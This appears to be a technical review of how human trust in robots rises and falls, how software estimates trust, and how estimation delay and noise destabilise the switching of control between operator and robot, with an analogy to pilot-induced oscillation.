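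Individual failures can matter more than the average. With d = 0.5, one failure takes trust from 0.90 to 0.45. The next five successes bring it to 0.51, 0.55, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68, so trust passes 0.65 again only on the fifth. Getting back to 0.90 takes 17 successes in all. Since the robot fails about once in every ten tasks, it will usually fail again before then.

The thresholds in the earlier worked example were 0.55 for a takeover and 0.65 for the robot's return. With d = 0.5, any failure causes a takeover, because halving complete trust leaves 0.50. With d = 0.1, trust that starts at 0.90 falls below 0.55 only after five failures in a row. The robot would need five successes to return, but it stops working once the operator takes over.

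The four-outcome table treats P, the level of trust that the robot's results support, as fixed, so the speed at which trust changes has no effect on where the loop ends. When trust responds to separate successes and failures, asymmetry lowers P, in this case from 0.90 to 0.64. The first failure ends autonomous mode, although the table predicts that the robot will stay in use because 0.64 is still above the takeover threshold of 0.55. The smooth model is reliable only when single events move trust by much less than its distance from the threshold.

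A ratio of five between d and u is probably too high for most people. If trust had settled by the end of Yang and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives ratios of about 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 for the three levels of reliability. With a ratio of 2, average trust in a robot that succeeds nine times in ten would be 0.82.

These ratios are smaller than the two and a half to three found by comparing points, because trust was mostly in the upper half of the scale. At 0.7, trust can fall by 0.7 but rise by only 0.3, so under this rule a failure would lower it 2.3 times as much as a success would raise it, even if u and d were equal. Part of the measured asymmetry may therefore come from the upper limit of the scale, although that depends on whether people's trust changes in proportion to the room available.

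### Trust that steadies with experience

If u and d are fixed, a failure at a given level of trust lowers trust by the same amount whether it is the first or the thousandth. This conflicts with evidence that a person's trust stabilizes with repeated experience of the same machine. Guo and Yang designed the model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) to reproduce this stabilization, the dependence of trust on its previous level, and the fact that failures affect trust more than successes do.

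The model describes trust with a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive quantities, α and β. Here they work as running scores for good and bad experience. The predicted level of trust is the distribution's mean:

T = α / (α + β)

Each success increases α by ws, and each failure increases β by wf. The starting values of α and β represent the person's initial attitude, which is harder to change when the starting sum α + β is larger.

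Suppose ws = 20 and wf = 50, and trust starts at 0.60, with α = 60 and β = 40. A success raises it to 80/120, or 0.67, while a failure lowers it to 60/150, or 0.40. If long experience has instead brought the scores to α = 600 and β = 400, trust is still 0.60, but a success raises it only to 0.608 and a failure lowers it to 0.571. Failures still have the greater effect, but each event moves trust at most about a seventh as much as before.

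If the robot's reliability r stays constant, trust approaches

r × ws / [r × ws + (1 − r) × wf].

This is the formula from the previous illustration, with ws and wf in place of u and d. The same ratio gives the same low long-run level, but in the Beta model trust eventually stops fluctuating around it. An operator whose trust follows this model would be most likely to cross a threshold early, which fits the finding that early errors matter more.

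Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while also looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, the fitted wf was larger than the fitted ws. Given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for Optimo, a probabilistic model by Xu and Dudek. Guo and Yang had to remove the behavioural information that Optimo normally uses, so the comparison does not show how well the full version of Optimo works.

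The model fit some participants poorly. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types: Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed the model; oscillators, whose trust swung widely throughout; and disbelievers, whose trust stayed very low whatever the drones did. The oscillators' swings were not the limit cycle described earlier, because the detector kept working however little anyone trusted it.

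The model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes. If a robot develops a fault after a long good record, the operator's trust will have steadied and will be slow to fall, so the operator may keep relying on the robot for too long.

### Who loses trust faster than they gain it

Group averages cannot show whether every person's trust falls faster than it recovers. Williams and colleagues looked for differences between people by fitting a separate model to each participant. Their robots flew or drove in a ring to search a square 50 km across for 30 survivors, and the participant chose the ring's width. A wide ring covered the ground faster, but a narrow one was better at confirming survivors.

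Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of five percentage points, and the simulation paused after 45 seconds without a report. They also solved subtraction problems for points. Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second.

The model is a switched linear one, meaning that it uses one linear equation in some conditions and another in others. Here, the first equation applies when the robots do worse than expected and the second when they do as well or better. Both have the form

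next T = A × T + B × P + G,

where T is trust in per cent and P now stands for performance relative to expectation. It compares how fast the robots have been finding survivors recently with their rate over the session so far. A is the share of present trust that carries over to the next time step, B is the strength of the response to performance, and G is a constant push. Each of the three can take a different value in the two equations. (Further equations keep trust from leaving the scale at either end.)

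Williams and colleagues then grouped people using only their two values of A. Trust changes more slowly when A is closer to 1. They called the three groups ambivalent, pessimistic and optimistic, which describe how trust responds, not how high it is.

| Group | Share of people | A, worse than expected | A, as expected or better | B, worse than expected | B, as expected or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
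| Ambivalent | 59% | 0.998 | 0.997 | 24.2 | 8.88 |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 0.988 | 0.997 | −2.72 | −4.78 |
| Optimistic | 8% | 0.996 | 0.971 | 202 | 114 |

The speed of adjustment is 1 − A. For the pessimistic group it is 0.012 when the robots disappoint and 0.003 when they do not, so trust adjusts about four times as fast in bad periods. In the optimistic group, trust adjusts about seven times as fast in good periods as in bad ones. In the ambivalent group, the two speeds are almost equal.

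On this measure, only a third of people showed the familiar pattern of losing trust quickly and regaining it slowly, and a few, the optimistic group, showed the opposite. This is evidence that the asymmetry is not universal, although the optimistic group is very small. The published percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, two fewer than the 51 who took part.

Ambivalent people are also somewhat asymmetric, because their values of B mean that a shortfall in performance moves trust 2.7 times as much as a surplus of the same size. This is close to the ratio that Yang and colleagues found by a different method, and Williams and colleagues cite the difference as a reason for using two equations. Most people in the study may therefore lose trust faster than they gain it, because of how they respond to performance rather than how quickly their trust adjusts.

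The pessimistic group's values of B are harder to interpret, because a negative B literally means that better performance lowers trust. More likely, something other than the rate of finding survivors changed these people's trust, and the negative B came from fitting the model to those changes. The 33% share is better read as a sign that people differ than as an estimate of how many operators are pessimists.

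People also may not stay in one group. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the largest prediction error in the second session was smaller with the group's shared model than with models fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people who responded differently in the two sessions, so that a model fitted closely to the first session predicted the second poorly.

A pessimistic operator may abandon a good robot after a bad spell, while an optimistic one may return to a faulty robot after a short run of good results. An allocation rule designed only to prevent disuse could therefore make misuse worse.

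### Apologies, explanations and denials

A robot can also try to limit the loss of trust after a failure by what it tells the operator. In the delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot responded to a failed delivery with one of four kinds of message. A short explanation named the fault, such as a mix-up of room numbers. A long explanation added what staff were doing to prevent a repeat. The third combined an apology with a promise, and the fourth denied that the robot had made a mistake, for example by blaming the room information it had received.

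Mangalindan and colleagues analysed 60 trials from each of 16 people. They assumed that trust was always either high or low and used each person's choices to infer when it changed. The table gives the estimated probabilities after each type of event.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
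| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Denial was best at preserving high trust but never restored low trust. Of the messages, only the long explanation had much chance of restoring it, and a successful delivery was about twice as likely to do so. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment cannot show how much trust people would have lost if the robot had said nothing. Because each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, the results concern trust in a fleet more than trust in one machine.

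A denial that kept trust high encouraged participants to choose the option with the lower average score. A successful autonomous delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned 12.5 points on average, while driving it by hand always earned 30. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that mislead people about a robot's responsibility, but see no ethical problem with denials when the robot was not at fault.

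Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested an apology with a real four-legged robot. Thirty students worked with it on two tasks based on construction work. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in a store in the other. It showed a happy face when it succeeded, and when it failed it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

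In the fetching task, average trust on a scale of 0 to 100 rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success and fell to 57.0 after the failure. After the apology, it rose to 65.6, regaining 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and then rose to 61.8, regaining 38% of the loss. The study had no comparison group without an apology, so some of the recovery may have happened without one.

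In the fetching task, trust fell by 19.5 points after the failure, much more than the 11.2 points it had risen after the earlier success. Relative to how far trust could move, though, the success had the larger effect. It closed 32% of the gap to complete trust, while the failure removed 25% of the trust that people had. The upper limit of the scale could explain the whole difference in points, and so could the fact that the success was the participants' first experience of the robot.

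After the fetching task, the apology also strongly restored ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was, but only partly restored ratings of its competence and consistency. Naderi and colleagues compared the five participants with the most favourable attitudes to robots with the five who had the least favourable. In the fetching task, the apology lowered the second group's trust further. With so few people, this only hints that a standard apology could backfire with the operators who are closest to giving up on the robot.

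### Whether trust itself has hysteresis

Unrein and colleagues proposed a hysteresis cycle for trust that includes both asymmetry and inertia, modeled on a magnet that keeps some of its magnetism after the outside field weakens. In their model, trust falls along one curve and recovers along another, and the fall is steeper. Near either end there is a stretch where new evidence has no effect, and this stretch gets longer the more time trust has spent there. After a person's first experiences, trust never returns to its original neutral state. Unrein and colleagues based the model on earlier findings and collected no data to test it.

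Three studies by overlapping groups of researchers come close to testing for hysteresis in trust. In each, people judged whether orange or blue was the more common colour in an image, with advice from an automated aid whose reliability changed gradually over 300 trials. If trust has hysteresis, it should differ at the same level of reliability depending on whether reliability rose or fell to reach that level.

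The clearest support comes from Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*. When an automated aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined. Trust also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%, even though the aid was perfect by the end. In a second experiment, trust rose when reliability went from 70% to 100%. The researchers concluded that trust has difficulty recovering from a period of very poor performance, and recommended that people start using automation only once it is reliable enough.

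Later work gave this result little support. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people to give their own answer before seeing the aid's advice. Trust did not differ between those whose aid improved and those whose aid got worse, and it did not change significantly over time in either group. However, people's reliance on the aid, measured by their tendency to switch to its answer, did follow its reliability.

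In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) told another 80 people the right answer after every trial. This time, those who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, but again neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability. This lasting first impression fits the idea that the effects of early experience are irreversible, but trust that hardly changes does not trace out a cycle.

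Simpler models can also produce a difference between the two groups. In the Beta model, trust depends on the total numbers of successes and failures, not on their order. Halfway through, people whose aid began at 100% would have seen more successes and would trust it more, even without hysteresis. By the end, the aid would have been right 75% of the time overall for both groups, so people with the same starting attitude, ws and wf would have equal trust. Holland and Neyedli report a difference that lasts to the end, which counts against the Beta model but could come from a strong first impression as easily as from a hysteresis cycle.

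An experiment to tell these explanations apart would have to take the same people from reliable to unreliable automation and back, and vary how long they spent with each. In all three colour studies, reliability changed in only one direction for each person.

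## How delayed and noisy trust estimates destabilise the allocation of control

The two-mode model assumes that the software receives an exact measure of the operator's trust without delay. Real estimates arrive late and contain errors. The delay makes trust swing further past each threshold, and random errors make the software switch modes when trust has hardly changed. Averaging the data reduces the random errors but lengthens the delay.

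### What estimators measure

Operators' own ratings are the most direct evidence of their trust, but collecting them interrupts the work. Between ratings, software can track the robot's performance, but this also introduces a lag. Williams and colleagues tested windows of 5 to 120 seconds of recent performance in their model of trust in search robots. A 30-second window gave the best fit for all participants together, while the three subgroups needed 90 or 120 seconds. An average over 120 seconds lags the robot's current performance by about a minute.

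Software can log interventions immediately, without any extra effort from the operator. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, found that people's trust ratings were much more closely related to how often they intervened than to how often the robot's software failed.

Sensors can gather evidence of trust even when the operator does nothing. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, studied people working with a robot arm that helped them pour chemicals. They approximated gaze from head direction and combined it with reaction time, body movement and features of the robot's motion. Their best model predicted which of two robot movements a person would prefer with 84% accuracy. It does not estimate the level of trust, and because it uses averages over each whole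 movement, it can show whether trust has risen or fallen only after the movement ends.

Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *PPTP*, recorded heart activity, skin conductance and muscle activity from 30 people who took turns with a robot arm to stack blocks. Their model classified trust as low, medium or high with 81.1% accuracy when it also used a measure of how well the stacking was going. Skin conductance alone reached 77.3%, and the stacking measure alone 73.1%. They avoided recording brain activity with EEG because the equipment is impractical on a construction site.

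The heart and skin data came in three-second windows, but the model may not be able to detect a change in trust that quickly, because participants rated their trust after each block and Guo and colleagues assumed that it stayed constant in between. The signals may also have reflected mental workload instead of trust. Trust ratings and workload both rose with task difficulty, so a model that recognised workload could have scored well. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) notes more generally that bodily signals often reflect stress or arousal, and that no single signal of trust is perfectly reliable.

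### Optimo step by step

Optimo, by Xu and Dudek, estimates operator trust from ratings, interventions and robot performance. Xu developed it with a simulated drone that used its camera to follow coastlines, roads and forest paths. The operator could take over steering at any time by holding a joystick and give control back by releasing it.

Optimo is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of probability rules that link trust at one moment to trust at the next and to what software can observe. It outputs a belief, which is a probability for each of 300 levels of trust between 0 and 1. At the start, every level is equally probable.

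Every three seconds, the software summarises up to five inputs. The first three are a performance score, p, for the boundary-following program, whether the operator steered, and whether the task had just changed, which would give the operator a reason to steer unrelated to trust. The other two are a button press reporting that the operator's trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and a full trust rating. These two are often missing, and Optimo then works without them.

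The first step predicts the new level of trust from the old one:

expected trust = previous trust + w0 + w1 × p + w2 × (p − previous p)

Xu fitted the weights separately for each person. For one participant, w0 was −0.0089, w1 was 0.0153 and w2 was 0.0029. That person's expected trust therefore rises by 0.0064 in each three-second window while the program works, falls by 0.0118 when the program first fails, and falls by another 0.0089 in each window until it recovers. (One table in the thesis gives the window as 300 seconds, but the text describes three-second changes.) Because trust can also change for other reasons, Optimo spreads the prediction over nearby levels, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

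The second step compares each possible level of trust with what the operator did. For the same participant,

probability of intervention = S(131.2 − 157.1T − 9,887ΔT + 83.84c)

where ΔT is the change in trust since the last window, and c is 1 if the task has just changed and 0 if it has not. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. With steady trust and an unchanged task, this person is almost certain to intervene at a trust of 0.80 and almost certain not to at 0.90, with even odds at about 0.84. An intervention is therefore good evidence that trust is below 0.84 or has just dropped, but it does little to separate a trust of 0.3 from one of 0.7.

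Button presses and ratings narrow the range of likely trust levels further. A report of increased trust makes levels above the previous one more likely, but the estimate allows for mistakes because participants admitted pressing the wrong button in haste. A full rating makes levels within about 0.1 of it more likely.

Optimo then combines the prediction and the evidence. For each new level T, it adds up the following product over every possible old level T′, and rescales the results so that all the probabilities sum to 1:

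likelihood of the evidence × probability of moving from T′ to T × old belief in T′

The result becomes the prior belief for the next window. After a mission, Optimo can also revise its earlier beliefs using later evidence, but this comes too late to help allocate control.

Xu trained Optimo on the first five sessions from each of 21 roboticists and tested it on the next five. The typical error in predicting their trust ratings was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with 150-second windows. Each person gave only five test ratings, and the predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for just a third of the participants. In a later study with 46 people, the typical error on new sessions was 0.14, and Optimo correctly predicted whether the operator would steer in 73% of windows.

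A trust estimate that updates every three seconds can lag by much longer than that. Suppose trust suddenly drops by 0.2 for a reason that the performance score misses. If the estimate moves by two of its assumed standard deviations, or 0.01, in each three-second window, it takes 20 windows, or one minute, to catch up. This is a rough calculation, not a measured lag. A larger assumed standard deviation would let the estimate move faster, but Xu found that larger values made the predictions of trust ratings worse and more variable.

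### Models with two hidden levels of trust

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler model in which trust is either high or low. Trust is a hidden state, meaning that software has to infer it from behaviour. As in Optimo, each update first predicts trust and then adjusts the prediction using evidence, but the output is a single number, the probability that trust is high.

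The model was fitted to data from 196 people who searched simulated buildings for gunmen. Before each building, a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armour, and the person accepted or rejected the advice. The model updates once per building. In the fitted model, a person with high trust has a 97.87% probability of accepting the advice, and a person with low trust has a 99.71% probability of rejecting it.

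With figures as extreme as these, one decision almost settles the estimate. The model starts with an 87% probability of high trust. If the person rejects the first recommendation, Bayes' rule gives

(0.87 × 0.0213) / (0.87 × 0.0213 + 0.13 × 0.9971) = 0.13.

If the person accepts it, the probability rises above 99.9%. The estimate therefore has very little lag but also very little memory, so a single rejection for an unrelated reason can overturn it. In practice it is close to a record of the last decision, which blurs the distinction between trust and reliance.

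Akash and colleagues then used the trust estimate, along with an estimate of mental workload, to control how much information the robot showed in tests with another 197 people. The software sometimes changed the amount of information rapidly from one building to the next. The model had been fitted to data from missions in which the amount never changed, so the data contained no evidence of how people respond to rapid changes. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of such changes may not be negligible. An estimator fitted to steady operation would have the same weakness if used to allocate control, because frequent switching may itself affect trust.

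Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, added self-confidence as a second hidden state. Their 340 participants steered a penguin past obstacles in ten rounds of an online game. Before each round, they chose whether to use an assistant that weakened or amplified their mouse movements, and afterwards they rated their self-confidence. The model updates once per round, using the choice and the rating.

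Their results show that how strongly an operator's use of the assistant indicates trust depends on the operator's self-confidence. When self-confidence is high, people with high trust use the assistant 89% of the time and people with low trust only 10%. Seeing a confident operator use it therefore multiplies the estimated odds of high trust by about 8.5. When self-confidence is low, people use the assistant about half the time whether their trust is high or low, so seeing them use it leaves the odds nearly unchanged. An allocation rule based on such evidence would respond quickly to confident operators and slowly to unconfident ones.

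Because behaviour provides so little evidence, the trust estimate for an unconfident person depends mainly on the model's predictions, which can alternate between low and high trust. Suppose a player's results keep getting worse with an assistant that amplifies mouse movements. In the fitted model, a player with low self-confidence and low trust has at least a 98% probability of moving to high trust after one round, then a probability above 90% of returning to low trust after the next. If self-confidence stayed low, an allocation rule that used this estimate could change the mode every round. Some of these probabilities may be based on few cases, because the model has 152 parameters and each person played only ten rounds.

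The lags in the table are inferred from how often each estimator updates, not measured. The accuracy figures cannot be compared directly because the estimators predict different things. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen high-trust case above a randomly chosen low-trust one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Estimator | Output | Accuracy | Update | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
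| Optimo, by Xu and Dudek | Level from 0 to 1 | Typical error 0.16 | Every 3 seconds | Seconds, or about a minute after an unexplained change |
| Akash and colleagues | Probability of high trust | Tested through decisions and response times, not trust ratings | Once per decision | One decision |
| Williams, Yuh and Jain | Probability of high trust | AUC 0.69 | Once per round | One round, longer if self-confidence is low |
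| Guo and colleagues | Low, medium or high | 81.1% correct | 3-second windows | Unknown within a block |
| Campagna and colleagues | Preferred movement of two | 84.07% correct | Once per movement | One movement |

### How a delay widens the swing

To isolate the effect of a delay, suppose that trust falls at a constant rate r1 in autonomous mode and rises at a constant rate r2 in manual mode. The thresholds L and H work as before and are h apart. If the estimate is perfect, trust moves back and forth between them. It takes h/r1 to fall and h/r2 to rise, so the period is h(1/r1 + 1/r2).

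Now suppose that the estimate shows trust as it was D minutes ago. When trust falls to L, the software leaves the robot in control for another D minutes, and trust falls by a further r1 × D. On the way up, trust overshoots H by r2 × D in the same way. This gives

swing = h + (r1 + r2)D

period = swing × (1/r1 + 1/r2).

Suppose trust falls by 0.02 per minute and rises by 0.01 per minute, with thresholds of 0.55 and 0.65. Without a delay, the swing is 0.10 and the period is 15 minutes. With a delay of five minutes, trust falls to 0.45 and rises to 0.70, so the swing is 0.25 and the period is 37.5 minutes.

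The delay makes switches less frequent, so a log with few switches is not evidence of a good trust estimate. The robot has control for a third of the time with or without the delay, but the delay lengthens each stretch of robot control from five minutes to 12.5.

Even with no band (h = 0), this delay would produce a swing of 0.15 and a period of 22.5 minutes. The period is then D(r1 + r2)²/(r1 × r2), which is always at least four times the delay, D. Pilots can cause a similar oscillation when they correct an aircraft's movements too late.

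The tolerable delay depends on how fast trust changes. The participant whose weights appear above lost trust at 0.178 per minute while the drone's program was failing and gained it at 0.128 per minute while it was working. If those were the rates in the two modes, a one-minute delay would widen a swing in trust from 0.10 to 0.41 and lengthen its period from 1.3 to 5.5 minutes. The same delay would have little effect with an operator whose trust changes over an hour.

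Constant rates are a simplification, because trust in the two-mode model slows as it approaches P, the level that the robot's results support, or T0, the operator's prior belief, and cannot overshoot either. If P is above L, a fixed delay cannot start a cycle in that model, because trust never falls to L and so neither does the delayed estimate.

A late estimate can still cause a switch at the wrong time. In the earlier example of lock-in, a fault that lasted five minutes lowered trust to just below 0.55. If the estimate were five minutes late, the software would take control from the robot nearly five minutes after the repair, when trust had recovered to 0.60. Trust would then drift down to 0.5, and the repaired robot would stay idle.

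### How random errors cause chattering

Random errors can make the software switch even if trust is constant. Suppose true trust is exactly in the middle of the band, which has width h, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. In autonomous mode only the lower threshold matters, so a false switch requires an estimate more than h/2 below true trust.

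| Width of the band | Chance of a false switch per estimate | Average wait at one estimate per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2s | 16% | 6 seconds |
| 4s | 2.3% | 44 seconds |
| 6s | 0.13% | 12 minutes |

After a false switch, crossing the upper threshold triggers the next switch. That threshold is just as far away, so another false switch is as likely as the first and the chattering continues. The chance of a false switch falls very quickly as the band widens.

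Optimo builds each belief from the previous one, so its errors are not independent. If an estimate is too low now, it will probably still be too low in three seconds. Treating the errors as independent would therefore overstate the band needed to reach the last row, putting it at 0.96, almost the entire scale, for Optimo's typical error of 0.16.

Persistent errors cause less chattering, but they move the thresholds. An estimate that is always 0.16 too low raises the effective thresholds from 0.55 and 0.65 to 0.71 and 0.81. In the two-mode model with P and T0 both at 0.8, the loop should always end in autonomous mode. With this error, the robot would never regain control after losing it, because trust would stop rising at 0.8, just below the upper threshold of 0.81.

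One remedy is to respond to changes in the trust estimate instead of its level, because a constant error then cancels out. In Xu's study with 46 people, the software compared the latest estimate with the highest or lowest of the previous 15 seconds. After a large enough drop, it slowed the drone and smoothed its steering, and after a large enough rise, it restored normal driving. The operator still decided when to take over. A rule for preventing disuse would also need to detect trust that is low but steady, which this kind of rule cannot do.

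### The cost of averaging

The usual remedy for independent errors is to average the last n estimates, which reduces the standard deviation of the error from s to s/√n. However, the average includes old values, so it lags by (n − 1)/2 sampling intervals while trust is rising or falling steadily.

The next table applies this to operator ratings that arrive every 45 seconds, each with an independent error of 0.1. The rates and band match those in the first delay example, and all numbers are illustrative.

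| Ratings averaged | Chance that the average is past the threshold | Added delay | Swing | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | None | 0.10 | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 16% | 1.1 minutes | 0.13 | 20 minutes |
| 16 | 2.3% | 5.6 minutes | 0.27 | 40 minutes |
| 36 | 0.13% | 13.1 minutes | 0.49 | 74 minutes |

The second column assumes that trust is in the middle of the band, and the last two columns ignore false switches. Successive averages share most of their ratings, so false switches would come in clusters. Averaging 36 ratings almost eliminates the chattering, but trust then swings across half the scale.

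If the estimates arrived once a second, averaging 36 of them would add only 17.5 seconds of delay and widen the swing by less than 0.01. Averaging can therefore reduce noise with little added delay when estimates are frequent and their errors are independent. Fast sensors may provide frequent readings whose errors are not independent. If heat raises an operator's skin conductance for a minute, sixty readings taken in that minute all contain roughly the same error.

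Many estimators use exponential smoothing instead of a plain average. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose it for tracking the probability that a human will override a robot:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × latest observation

The observation is 1 if the human overrides the robot at that step and 0 otherwise. The recommended λ, the weight on the previous estimate, is high for operators who behave consistently and low for operators whose engagement changes quickly. If errors are independent, λ = 0.9 leaves 23% of the random error, and the estimate lags by nine steps when the true value changes steadily. Raising λ to 0.99 leaves 7% of the error but increases the lag to 99 steps.

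A good model of trust can improve on this trade-off. Optimo lowers its estimate as soon as the drone's program fails, without waiting for the operator to react. The benefit depends on how accurately the model predicts this operator's response to failure.

Another approach is to adjust the robot's share of control gradually. *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024) describes a system that estimates trust with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against a prediction according to their uncertainties. The system uses this estimate to continuously adjust a mobile robot's degree of automation. In a navigation experiment with 20 people, operator workload was 14.3% lower than with a system that switched control completely. Under gradual control, a small error in the estimate causes only a small change in the robot's share, so control does not chatter around a switching threshold. As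 with the thermostat at high gain, a delay can still cause oscillation if the share responds too strongly to the estimate.

### Evidence that depends on the mode

All these calculations assume that evidence of the same quality arrives in both modes, but interventions do not meet this condition. An operator who leaves the controls alone while the robot is driving gives some evidence of trust. When the operator is driving, there is nothing to intervene in, so the absence of interventions provides no evidence about trust.

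When Banik and Hovakimyan estimate the override rate from repeated runs of a task, they deal with this by counting only the steps at which the robot was in control and had not asked to hand over. They divide the number of overrides by the number of those steps. If the operator overrode the robot at 5 of 50 such steps and then drove for another 200 steps, the correct estimate would still be 10%. Counting all 250 steps would reduce it to 2%, as if the operator had become more willing to leave the robot alone.

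As printed, their smoothing formula, which updates the estimate during a run, omits this condition. If software kept applying the formula while the operator drove, it would count every step as one without an override. With λ = 0.9, 20 steps of manual driving would reduce the estimate to 12% of its earlier value. Software that treated few overrides as a sign of trust would then return control to the robot that the operator had just overridden. The operator would override it again, and the cycle could repeat without any change in trust. Banik and Hovakimyan tested their switching policy on a simulated drone with a simulated human, but the software was given the human's override probabilities, so the test does not show how the estimator would behave in such a loop.

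Ignoring the manual steps avoids this false recovery but freezes the estimate at its last value. The delay then grows by a minute for every minute of manual driving instead of staying constant at D, and the software cannot detect whether the operator's trust has recovered. If the estimate was below the upper threshold when manual mode began, interventions alone can never raise it to that threshold.

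A lack of varied data also makes it harder to correct the model behind the estimate. To fit their trust model, Williams and colleagues had to assume that performance and trust varied enough in the recordings to separate the effects of the model's parameters, a condition called persistency of excitation. This condition fails while the robot is idle. Data from a robot that works only on easy ground may meet it but still poorly predict how the operator would respond on difficult ground.

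Some evidence for the trust estimate is available even while the operator drives. The operator can still rate the robot, although a rating of an idle robot may only repeat an old opinion. Xu's drone offers a better source, because its boundary-following program keeps running while the operator steers, and the screen shows the program's and the operator's steering commands as separate arrows. The operator can see what the robot would have done, and the software can keep scoring its performance. This works only for robots that can calculate an action without carrying it out, and it cannot reveal mistakes that appear only when the robot carries out the action.

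## Pilot-induced oscillation and what it shows about delay

Aviation has a long record of delay making loops between a person and a machine unstable. In a pilot-induced oscillation, an aircraft pitches or rolls back and forth because the pilot's corrections keep taking effect too late. The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) attributes most of the severe ones to flaws in the aircraft's design, especially in its control system, although accident reports often blame the pilot. The review committee therefore preferred to call them "pilot-involved" oscillations.

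Pilot-induced oscillation appears only when the pilot and the aircraft act on each other. The aircraft usually stays stable if the pilot leaves the controls alone, and the oscillation can occur even when the pilot has years of experience.

### How late corrections keep an oscillation going

An aircraft's nose can overshoot its target for the same reason the room temperature does in the thermostat example. If the nose is too high, the pilot pushes the stick forward, but the correction takes effect late, partly because the pilot takes time to react and partly because the aircraft takes time to respond.

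In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) described this loop with the crossover model. They examined how a highly trained operator kept a displayed error close to zero while controlling simulated machines that responded differently to the stick. When the stick set the machine's speed, the operator's movements were almost a scaled copy of the error 0.14 seconds earlier. When the stick set the machine's acceleration, the operator had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds.

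The operator adapted to each machine in such a way that the two together behaved much the same every time, at least over the range of frequencies that matters for stability:

rate of correction now = w × error D seconds ago

Here w is the gain and D is the total delay. If w is 3 per second, an error of one degree produces a correction of three degrees per second.

Whether the loop is stable depends on how far the correction lags behind the oscillation, which engineers measure as an angle, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. The pilot's command sets how fast the nose moves, not where it points, and this alone puts the nose's position 90 degrees behind the command. At a total lag of 180 degrees, the corrections sustain the oscillation instead of opposing it. The delay can therefore use up another 90 degrees, and whatever it leaves is the phase margin, the loop's distance from instability:

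phase margin = 90° − wD

The product wD comes out in radians, each of which is about 57.3 degrees. The values in the table are illustrations.

| Gain w (radians per second) | Delay D (seconds) | Lag from the delay | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 52° | 38° |
| 3 | 0.5 | 86° | 4° |
| 5 | 0.3 | 86° | 4° |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 43° | 47° |

With a gain of 3, the margin falls to zero at a delay of 0.52 seconds. The oscillation then stays the same size, and each cycle lasts 2.1 seconds, four times the delay. The pilot makes the strongest correction when the nose is furthest from the target, but the correction takes effect a quarter of a cycle later, as the nose passes the target, and carries it equally far to the other side. The trust loop with a single threshold and a late estimate also had a period of at least four times the delay.

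A lower gain would allow a longer delay but make the flying less precise. In McRuer and Krendel's model, the typical error in tracking a slowly moving target is inversely proportional to w, so doubling the gain halves the error. Pilots therefore have good reason to raise their gain near the ground or another aircraft, where an oscillation is also most dangerous.

The model approximates the behavior of trained people who are giving one task their continuous attention. Most flying does not involve such attention to one task, which is one reason severe oscillations are rare.

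### The three categories

The report's chapter on types of event, the National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997), sorts oscillations into three categories.

In category I, the pilot and the aircraft both respond roughly in proportion to their inputs, and neither changes its behaviour during the event. The crossover model describes this case well. The usual causes are too much delay or an aircraft that is too sensitive to the controls. Many of these events are mild and happen while a pilot is getting used to an aircraft. Testing of the Saab J-35 in 1960 produced 15 incidents, seven of them on a pilot's first flight in it. The pilot can normally stop the oscillation by easing off the controls, unless the situation demands tight control.

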